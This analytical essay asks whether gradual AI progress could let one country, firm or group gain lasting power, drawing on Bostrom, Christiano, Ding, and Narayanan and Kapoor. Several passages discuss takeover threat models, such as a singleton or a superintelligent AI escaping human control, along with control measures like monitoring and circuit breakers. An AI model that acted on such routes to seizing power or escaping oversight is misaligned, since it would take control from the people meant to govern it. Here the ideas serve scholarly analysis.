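# Whether gradual AI progress creates distinctive routes to concentrated power

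## What the question is, and what would count as a distinctive route

New technologies often shift power towards the people and countries that use them best, and artificial intelligence (AI) will probably do some of this too. A stronger claim is that AI could put one country, one company or a handful of people in a position from which nobody could remove them. The best-known argument for this claim assumes that one AI project pulls ahead so far and so quickly that no rival can respond. If AI instead improves step by step, with several developers close behind one another, the argument loses its main premise, though its conclusion could still be true. AI might then redistribute power much as steam and electricity did, or it might open ways of gaining and holding power that those technologies never offered.

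### The argument from a sudden jump

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considered whether one AI project might get far enough ahead of all others to dictate the future. The project would need a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project can have this advantage without using it. If it used the advantage to suppress its competitors, it could form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency might be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.

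Much then depends on the takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond the combined intellect of present humanity. A fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, a slow one decades or centuries. He expressed the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, every gain in its ability adds to optimization power, which helps produce further gains. Partly for this reason, he thought a slow takeoff was less likely than a fast or moderate one, though he did not rule it out.

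He compared these durations with the gaps between the first and second countries in six technology races of the twentieth century. The Soviet Union had a fission bomb about 49 months after the United States. The United States put a person into space about one month after the Soviet Union. The longest gap, about 60 months, was for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. If the gaps between AI projects are similar, the winner of a fast takeoff would finish before the runner-up had begun, while in a slow takeoff several projects would be under way at the same time and none would get an overwhelming lead.

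The moderate case is the interesting one because Bostrom's argument no longer depends on an overnight leap. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and it starts six months before its nearest rival. It reaches superintelligence in month twelve. The rival, moving at the same pace, doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen. The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader still finishes three months before the rival's growth turns explosive. This result depends on acceleration late in the process and on the assumption that the leader can disable its rivals within those few months.

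In an influential reply, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If the worse version has nearly the same economic and military value, the world will already contain AI that is almost as good by the time the most capable AI arrives. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, set out and disputed a fuller version of this reply that he had often heard. On this view, progress will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects that trade and steal one another's technology. Rivals will be only slightly weaker than the leader, and coalitions will make up the difference.

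### Three senses of "gradual"

This reply combines several claims. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* opens with the complaint that people who argue for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often turn out, when pressed, to mean something unexpected. "Gradual" is ambiguous too. It can mean that capability rises without jumps, that no large gap opens between developers, or that use of the technology spreads slowly. A person may accept any one of these and reject the others.

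AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability) defines a discontinuity, or jump, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. The paper finds no convincing reason to expect large discontinuities in AI more often than in other technologies, where they are very rare, but it treats the question as open. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the technology, so a jump need not create a gap between developers. For example, a researcher might publish a breakthrough that advances every developer at once.

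A gap without a jump is just as possible, and it matters more for the question of power. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* gives the example of rifles, which improved a little each decade. No single improvement made them suddenly useful, yet nations rich enough to manufacture them held a large advantage over those that could not. Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists both Christiano and Kokotajlo as expecting AI development without a discontinuity, but only Kokotajlo as allowing that a single project could get massively ahead.

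Slow use of AI is another separate case. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years with little visible effect on the economy and then transform it within a short time. In an invented example, if AI-driven activity starts at 1 per cent of world output and quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent, total output rises from 100 to about 106 after one year, 121 after two, 172 after three and 367 after four. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but most people would notice little in the first year and could hardly miss the change in the fourth. Capability can also advance quickly while regulators, firms and customers are slow to respond. That delay helps rivals only if it holds back the leader too. An army or an AI laboratory that adopts AI early may even gain from the rest of society adopting it late.

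Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and similarly an eight-year doubling before a two-year one). A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent a year a doubling takes about 23 years. Output in a "slow" takeoff can therefore go from doubling every 23 years to doubling in one year, provided that a four-year doubling comes in between. The invented economy above narrowly fails to meet this definition, because it more than doubles in its fourth year after growing by less than 80 per cent over the previous four years. Bostrom classified takeoffs by their duration rather than by the order of doublings, and much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate in Bostrom's vocabulary.

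World output has nearly always followed the four-to-one pattern. For AI Impacts, Kokotajlo searched historical estimates of world output for doublings that were not preceded by a doubling at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one around the beginnings of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution is not among them, so by this measure it was a slow takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The forecast it discusses is similarly steep. The researcher Tom Davidson expected about three years between AI able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI able to do all of them.

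Gradual progress is growth in AI capability without a sudden jump that puts one system far ahead of all others, though the growth may be fast. The definition doesn't settle whether such a gap can build up bit by bit, and much of the disagreement is about that question.

### When a route is distinctive

If AI progresses gradually, the natural comparison is with a general-purpose technology such as steam power or electricity. Such a technology improves for decades, comes to be used in most sectors, and needs many complementary changes (new factories, skills and laws) before it delivers its full benefits. How much power it gives its first users depends heavily on diffusion, which can mean its spread to rival developers or into everyday use. Bostrom described diffusion to rivals as a headwind against the leader, since followers can copy what the leader had to invent. He added that the headwind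 need not grow with the gap. A follower too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front.

A route to concentrated power is distinctive if it meets three conditions: it rests on a property that earlier general-purpose technologies lacked, it needs no sudden jump in AI capabilities, and it ends in an advantage that rivals cannot undo.

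A country that adopts AI early, grows rich and buys a bigger army is relying on no new property, because steam power could do the same for the countries that industrialised first. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would be different, because an army with railways still needed people to follow orders, and those people could refuse. An owner can copy an AI system at will, and Bostrom observed that the parts of such a system, unlike human employees, need not have preferences that conflict with the system's goals. Speed is a harder case. AI moves faster than steam did, but this is a difference of degree, and it seems to amount to a new property only where something on the rivals' side does not speed up to match, such as passing a law or building a power station.

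The condition about jumps excludes Bostrom's fast takeoff, in which the outcome is decided within a few days. It includes the rifle, and it would include a developer that withheld many small discoveries until they added up to a large lead.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons clearly fails the test of permanence. It was an enormous advantage, but it lasted about four years. A leader who used a similar period to disable every competing programme would have passed the test. Rivals can also undo an advantage without catching up. A state with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, can refuse the demands of a much richer and better-armed opponent. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them, and that a technology that would have conquered the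 world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

A route can fail this test and still do great harm. For example, the process by which European armies conquered people with rifles was an ordinary one, but those people still suffered greatly.

### Who gains power, and over whom

"One actor" can mean a country, a company or a small group inside a state, and each faces different rivals who would have to undo its advantage. A country's rivals are other states, while a company faces its competitors and its own government. A group inside a state has to overcome courts, legislators, soldiers and voters, but it could entrench itself at home without coming close to world domination. A distinctive route therefore need not end in a decisive strategic advantage.

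Bostrom separated the people who build a system from the people who control whether and how they build it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. The US military controlled the technical experts, and the government directed the military and answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Grace found this plausible, but noted that the country was already a large fraction of the world and that any small group within it would have struggled to do the same.

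Companies start with a smaller share of the world's resources. In the same discussion, Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold gain would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. He also thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's.

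That last remark shows why we should also distinguish between the means of gaining power. Economic power is the ability to outproduce and outspend others, military power is the ability to defeat or disarm them, and political power is control over the institutions whose decisions bind them. Having one kind does not automatically give an actor another, and it isn't obvious that any of them requires superintelligence. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who finds it extremely implausible that high-level AI would arrive before AI that an ingenious, well-resourced group could use to decisive effect.

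### The competing positions

Some writers reject the premise of gradual progress. In an exchange about takeoff speeds (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued against Christiano that small technical steps often have large effects. By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, and they argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no capability threshold has particular significance.

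Several arguments fall between them. They assume gradual progress, at least for the sake of argument, and still conclude that power is likely to become concentrated. Kokotajlo thinks that a modest technical lead could become decisive. Another argument is that one country could use AI to outgrow the rest of the world. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence would give whichever country leads a decisive economic and military advantage, a claim that can be examined with or without assuming a sudden jump. The last argument is about power within a state. If AI can do the work of the people rulers have always depended on, a small group might rule without their cooperation.

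## How steam, electricity and computing changed the balance of power

Steam power, electricity and the computer each helped some countries overtake others. Political scientists disagree about whether countries rise by inventing such technologies first or by putting them to use throughout their economies. A short lead at the frontier of AI research could matter a great deal if countries rise by inventing first. It would matter much less if they rise through widespread use, and overtaking a rival would then take decades.

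### Invention or use

In the more familiar account, a breakthrough creates a few new, fast-growing industries, or "leading sectors", and one country dominates innovation in them, collects monopoly profits, and moves ahead of its rivals. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding proposed a different mechanism in his doctoral thesis (Ding 2021), which he later developed in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

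Ding argues that a general-purpose technology does little on its own. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Electricity raised productivity only once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which also required power stations, steam turbines and better machine tools. Every industry has to make different adjustments of this kind. The work takes many ordinary engineers, so a country that trains them in large numbers will adopt the technology faster than one that has a few brilliant inventors. Ding calls the education and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". Faster adoption brings higher productivity growth for decades, which gives the country a larger and more efficient economy than its rivals. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a ChinaTalk interview about this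 research, Ding explained that he concentrates on economic power because it converts most easily into other kinds, including military strength.

We can test the two theories because they disagree about when and where the gains appear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of Ding's book, explains the difference. On the leading-sector view, the largest effects come soon after the invention, in a handful of industries. On Ding's view, they come decades later, across many industries, and favour the country where engineering skill is most widespread, even if the invention came from elsewhere.

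### Three industrial revolutions

The first case is Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840, when it overtook France and the Netherlands. If leading sectors explain this rise, cotton textiles should account for most of the gain, and the gain should come soon after the famous inventions. Ding found that industrial output and productivity began to climb steeply only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame. He attributes the climb to iron machinery, which spread gradually through the whole British economy. In his account, Britain's advantage lay more in the technical knowledge of its average mechanic than in inventors such as James Watt. Mechanics got part of their training from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes.

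Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain in efficiency as well as size. The leading-sector view points instead to Germany, whose chemical industry was the most advanced in the world. Ding attributes the American rise to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts. American firms applied the same methods to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products, and universities across the country taught practical mechanical engineering. Although Germany had better chemists, the Americans were also better at using basic chemical processes across many industries.

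The third case is Japan. In the 1980s its firms were winning large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. The leading-sector theory implies that it should have. Japan's productivity reached about 90 per cent of the American level but stalled in the 1990s. Ding concedes that fiscal and monetary policy contributed, but his own explanation is that Japanese businesses were slow to adopt computers because Japan trained too few software engineers and concentrated them in a few centres of excellence. The United States had more decentralised universities, which built up computer science faster, and it also attracted engineers from abroad.

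The Japanese case is important to the theory because Japan dominated new industries without being good at spreading technology, and the predicted change of leadership never came. Countries that dominate new industries usually have both strengths, so their success fits both explanations. The Soviet Union, which Ding discusses in the interview, looks similar to Japan. It did very well on the usual measures of innovation, such as research spending and the number of scientists, but its planned economy was bad at moving new technology from the laboratory into ordinary firms.

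### Objections to the theory

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discussed the book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. They accepted much of its historical account but raised several objections, and Ding replied to some of them.

The political scientist David Kang offered a simpler explanation for Japan. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per head to match the American economy, which nobody expected. Ding answered that he measures power by combining economic size and efficiency, and that Japan was a serious challenger on this measure. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per head peaked at around 85 per cent of the American figure, and its total output reached 71 per cent.

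However, these two figures can't rest on the same prices. Ding puts Japan's population at about half that of the United States, so with 85 per cent of US output per head, Japan's total output would be only about 43 per cent of the US total. The higher figure probably reflects a very strong yen. Kang therefore seems to be right that Japan was unlikely to become the larger economy, however many software engineers it trained. That leaves Ding's theory to explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up, which is still interesting but is weaker evidence about the rise and fall of great powers.

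Another problem is that the theory may rely on hindsight. Daniel Drezner argued that it helps only if we can tell in advance which inventions will become general-purpose technologies. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen made a related complaint that Ding doesn't specify which institutions produce good skill infrastructure, so we risk inferring that a country had it just because the technology spread there. In response to the first criticism, Ding pointed to researchers who try to identify general-purpose technologies early, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent use the vocabulary of a given invention. He largely granted the point about institutions, writing that their form has changed from one revolution to the next while their function of widening the supply of engineers has stayed the same.

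Drezner also found the theory "devoid of politics". A new technology creates losers, who may block it. Wei and Solingen gave the example of American politicians obstructing renewable energy. They added that a country's access to foreign technology depends on trade rules, supply chains and the decisions of stronger states. Ding suggested that decentralised systems may handle these conflicts better, but he left the question to future research.

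Wei and Solingen asked whether AI might be a special case, because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread by replicating itself. Ding's reply didn't address this question. Ding's mechanism depends on people at every step, and adoption is slow because thousands of engineers have to learn the technology and adapt it to one industry after another. If AI systems could do that work themselves, a shortage of engineers would no longer hold back a country that could afford to run enough of these systems. Neither the long delay nor the advantage of a broadly educated population would then be assured.

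### Military power: the case of electricity

A rich country doesn't automatically have a better army, so the military effects have to be considered separately. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. He thought that if civilian firms continued to lead its development, AI might spread quickly between armed forces and narrow the gaps between them. But he noted that the cost of computing could keep the most advanced systems out of reach for all but the wealthiest countries. In 2019, Drezner made a similar claim about general-purpose technologies as a whole.

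In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) disputed this levelling effect. They argued that such a technology produces a "general-purpose military transformation", which differs from the effects of a new weapon in three ways. Its effects are broad, because the technology improves many military activities a little. Some are indirect, because the technology also raises the output of the factories that supply the armed forces. The effects are also slow to appear, for the same reasons that the economy is slow to adopt the technology. Since most of the expertise and equipment is civilian, armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry gain the most.

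Their main evidence is the history of electricity. Armies and navies used it for searchlights, telephones, radio and controlling guns. People in the 1890s had imagined that electrical weapons would transform war, and one writer predicted rays of destruction, which never appeared. Electricity's most important effects in the First World War may have come through intelligence. The British tracked German ships and submarines by their radio signals and broke German diplomatic codes.

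*Engines of power* gives dates that show how slowly these uses matured. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy had wireless telegraphy by 1900. Both sides used it in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, yet in 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a patchy global network. Aircraft carried radios by the end of the First World War, but they worked badly, and Germany didn't equip its whole air force with a complete set until 1938, half a century after Hertz's demonstration. The Royal Navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of its battle fleet could fire their guns together from a central position.

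The delay had both technical and human causes. The United States Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Armed forces also struggled to keep skilled people. Shortly before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the American army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

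Electricity's indirect effect, through manufacturing, was slower still and probably larger. American factories electrified on a large scale only in the 1920s, about four decades after the first practical dynamos and light bulbs, and too late to explain how the United States overtook Britain before 1914. By the Second World War, electrified factories were decisive in a way that no electrical weapon had been. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the war, more than Britain and Germany combined.

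Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry made the difference. The Russian armed forces were keen on electricity and trained scientists, funded research and subsidised firms. They did well in some fields. Japan sent a delegation to learn about Russian electric mines in 1877, and the Russians pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and bought critical parts abroad, and its output of electricity per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. The consequences showed at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914. One of the two main Russian armies had just 25 telephones, and the Russians sent many radio messages unencrypted, so the Germans knew their marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners.

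Russia was poorer than Britain, and its armed forces might have been worse at adopting any new technology. To address this possibility, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which appeared at about the same time but were not a general-purpose technology. Russia nearly kept up in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, the best of them equal to foreign models, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine designed to lay mines. A small group of specialists could build and run a good submarine, but equipping a whole army with telephones and radios required an entire industry.

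The comparison is a good one, but it involves only two countries and two technologies, and Russia also lost at Tannenberg for other reasons. It is also more informative about backward countries than about close competitors. Germany had a strong electrical industry of its own, and Britain's skill with radio didn't prevent four years of war between them. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology reinforces the existing military balance if the strongest armed forces also have the strongest civilian industry behind them, but that otherwise it may not.

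Some researchers estimate that AI's military effects could take until around the 2050s to mature if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They base this date on a single analogy and warn that AI differs from electricity in relevant ways, such as its capacity for autonomous action.

### What the Industrial Revolution did to everyone else

Ding's cases are contests between countries that were already among the strongest in the world. In those contests, leads took decades to build and rivals often caught up, which might reassure someone who worries about concentrated power. But most countries were not in the contest, and for them the Industrial Revolution meant a large and lasting loss of relative power.

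The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated the United Kingdom's share of world output at about 1.1 per cent in 1500, 2.9 per cent in 1700, 5.2 per cent in 1820 and 9.1 per cent in 1870. Britain's share therefore roughly tripled from 1700, shortly before the first practical steam engines, to 1870. Another estimate puts the increase at about eightfold, but Maddison's figures support that only if the count begins in 1500. That adds two centuries in which Britain had almost no steam power and for which the figures are rough. Even a threefold increase is remarkable, and by 1870 a country with about one in forty of the world's people was producing about one eleventh of its goods and services.

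The gap between early and late industrialisers kept growing after Britain's share had peaked. Income per head in Britain was roughly five times that of Mali in 1800 and is roughly 25 times as high today, even though Mali has access to nearly all the technologies that made Britain rich. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found a likely reason when they studied the spread of 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. New technologies have reached poor countries with ever shorter delays, but the difference in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has grown. Ding's point about use and invention also applies on this global scale, where it puts late industrialisers at a disadvantage.

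Industrial technology also helped Europeans to conquer other peoples. The historian Daniel Headrick estimates that they controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and about 84 per cent in 1914. Steam power let them send gunboats up rivers against wind and current, as the British did in China during the First Opium War of 1839–42. Telegraph cables let governments direct distant campaigns, and quinine kept European soldiers alive in places where malaria had killed them. New weapons could make battles extremely one-sided. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 of its own men.

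Technology was only part of the explanation. In 1757, before Watt had improved the steam engine, the East India Company won control of Bengal, largely by conspiring with the ruler's commanders and employing Indian troops. Industrial weapons did not always work in Europe's favour either. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. It seems that industrial technology made conquest much cheaper, and that Europeans then attempted far more of it.

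### Why no country won outright

Even at its height, Britain was far from having a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Over nine-tenths of world output came from elsewhere, much of it from countries that were also industrialising. A coalition of those countries could easily have outproduced Britain.

Britain tried to stop its industrial methods from spreading. Until 1824 the law forbade skilled craftsmen to emigrate, and until 1843 it restricted the export of machinery. These laws failed because thousands of workers knew the methods and some of them left anyway. Samuel Slater, who had learned the cotton trade in Derbyshire, sailed for America in 1789 and was soon building spinning machinery in Rhode Island. Within about a century the United States had overtaken Britain. Japan started later still, but by 1905 it had defeated Russia. When a lead takes several generations to build,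 determined followers have plenty of time to catch up.

Conquest also depended on cooperation from the conquered. Most of the soldiers who held India for Britain were Indians. In 1857 many of them mutinied, and the British needed more than a year to regain control, with help from Indian soldiers who had stayed loyal. Every further conquest would have required recruiting, paying and trusting more soldiers and officials.

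For AI to open a distinctive route to power, it would have to weaken at least one of these checks. A leader might keep its discoveries secret more successfully than the British did, grow too quickly for anyone to copy it in time, or need fewer people to obey it. If AI does none of this, the comparison with steam holds, but it offers little comfort to countries that adopt AI late. The advantage industrial countries had over the rest can be called temporary only loosely, since British rule in Bengal lasted 190 years.

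## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades, as those of steam and electricity did. They give their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, which could become superintelligent and slip out of human control. They think AI is a tool, will remain one for the foreseeable future, and should be governed as one. They offer this forecast as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. It covers AI far more advanced than today's, but they don't claim to know what comes after that.

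### Why they expect slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several meanings of "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and the product's spread through society may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Most benefits and harms appear only once people use AI, so the slowest stage largely determines how quickly they arrive.

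Adoption is especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work with colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor catalogued about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic shows why caution is reasonable. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

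Safety concerns also slow the process of turning methods into products. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed the collection of better data, but this took more than two decades because nobody could safely test large numbers of unreliable cars on public roads. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

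Narayanan added newer evidence in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to machine-learning researchers. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because an AI agent that is right 70 per cent of the time might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, in which case a firm could safely automate those tasks. If the agent might instead fail unpredictably at any task, the firm could hardly automate work with it safely.

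Invention might also be slow, since researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas, but the argument doesn't depend on this. Even if AI improved its own methods without limit, a clinical trial would still need thousands of patients and several years. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the important limits lie outside AI systems, so a better design would not remove them.

For the same reason, Narayanan rejects the Manhattan Project comparison, in which the first country to reach some milestone in AI capability collects the economic rewards. He thinks the rewards depend on decades of work by the people who use the technology, which agrees with Ding's account of earlier great powers. However, an AI laboratory or an army may adopt AI well before everyone else, and a government surveilling its citizens may tolerate errors that a hospital would not. The argument is therefore stronger for whole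 economies than for a small group that can quickly change how it works.

### Why they expect people to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think we should worry about it more than about intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Compared with people who had no technology, we are already "superintelligent". AI is another such tool, so the relevant contest is between AI acting alone and people using AI. Apart from a few tasks such as chess, where calculation speed is decisive, they don't expect AI acting alone to do much better than people using AI.

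Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that capable systems become dangerous only if they also acquire a great deal of power, and they want to prevent that. Many people who fear superintelligence think AI can't be kept from acquiring that power, and they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals.

Control in this sense doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think that under such a rule, either the person would approve decisions without really checking them, or firms that followed the rule would lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security. A firm can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, limit its access to what its task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They expect more and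 more jobs to consist of this sort of supervision, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to minding machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor think firms have a commercial reason to control their AI, because poorly controlled AI will usually make too many mistakes to be profitable. Waymo, which was cautious about deploying self-driving cars, became the leader in safety and did well commercially, while its rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But they admit that competition had the opposite effect in social media, where harms were hard to trace to particular products and regulators were slow to act. The social media example is worrying because a loss of political influence may be just as hard to trace to one company's AI.

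These arguments concern the power of people relative to machines and don't address how that power is divided among people. If AI remains a tool under human control, its owners can do more with it, and those who own the most may gain the most. Better methods of control would make AI more dependable for dictators as well as hospitals.

### What they claim about concentrated power

Narayanan and Kapoor list the concentration of power among the systemic risks of AI, together with inequality, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarian rule. They think that if AI is a normal technology, these risks are far more important than the risk of an AI escaping human control. The harm would come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests, with AI amplifying existing instabilities. They expect it to be extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.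 Their thesis is therefore compatible with a large shift of power towards a few companies or governments.

This concern explains much of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many actors have powerful AI. Governments could try this by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think such rules would be hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is already widespread. The rules would also reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

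Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. Some of the measures they recommend should help whatever AI turns out to be, such as protecting the free press, setting up early-warning systems and shielding whistleblowers. Others are riskier. Releasing models openly and dividing authority among several regulators would make AI harder to monopolise, but they concede that these steps could also make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. They don't think a compromise would satisfy both people who want a few closely watched developers because they fear superintelligence and people who want many developers because they fear monopoly. They would pursue the riskier measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

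*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that because capable open-weight models were by then only months behind the best closed ones, a government serious about keeping dangerous capabilities scarce would have to decide which models and research anyone could publish, and tighten those controls with every new advance. On this view, nonproliferation could itself concentrate power in the state. The warning is fair, although making models widely available doesn't spread power evenly. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but an actor with a hundred times as many chips can run far more copies of it.

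Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that they thought needed separate study. When others compare AI to nuclear weapons, they answer that nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build warheads but not unsafe power stations, since the builders would have suffered most of the damage themselves. This reply doesn't apply to weapons, so someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about hospitals, firms and regulators and still believe that a country with better AI would win a war.

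### Transformation without lasting leverage

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk in London, the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether a technology as important as the steam engine gives anyone much influence over the long-term future. He was addressing effective altruists, people who try to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible. Many of them reasoned that AI would transform the world, so working on it was a good way to shape the future.

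Garfinkel replied that this doesn't follow. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people living today. The Industrial Revolution changed almost everything, yet it's hard to think of anything the man could have done with a lasting and foreseeable effect. Leverage in Garfinkel's sense requires an outcome that could go either way and will then stay fixed. He found few historical examples of choices that lasted even for centuries, apart from those that shaped the major religions. He also doubted that anyone would soon make irreversible decisions about AI, even if progress were rapid.

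The same reasoning partly applies to someone who wants power. An early industrialist could become very rich without having any say over who would govern Britain a century later. But Garfinkel's Englishman wants to do good, so he must foresee which actions will have good effects. A ruler who only wants to stay in office needs much less foresight, because he only has to defeat each challenge as it comes, and AI might help him do that. Garfinkel presented his doubts as reasons for more research and still thought work on AI more promising than most alternatives.

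### Can AI forecast better than people?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will enable anyone to foresee political events much better than everyone else, or to persuade people to do almost anything. Either ability would give an actor an advantage that steam and electricity never offered. In both areas, they suspect that human performance is already close to the limit and that much of the remaining error is irreducible because the events themselves are partly random.

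"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its selected professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI could overtake them by the middle of 2027. By July, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, the most accurate people in the field. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

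These results don't yet refute the prediction, because parity falls short of a meaningful lead and one tournament is weak evidence of one. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such successes to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. The Cup also wasn't limited to geopolitics. One recent question in the series was about an Ethiopian election, but another was about the Pope's travels. The winning AI beat other entrants individually, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking particularly of teams.

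People may also remain better at some kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on standard questions, but points to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at these. Experts at the institute thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters. Conditional questions would matter a great deal to anyone trying to gain power, because they would need to predict what would happen if they acted on a plan.

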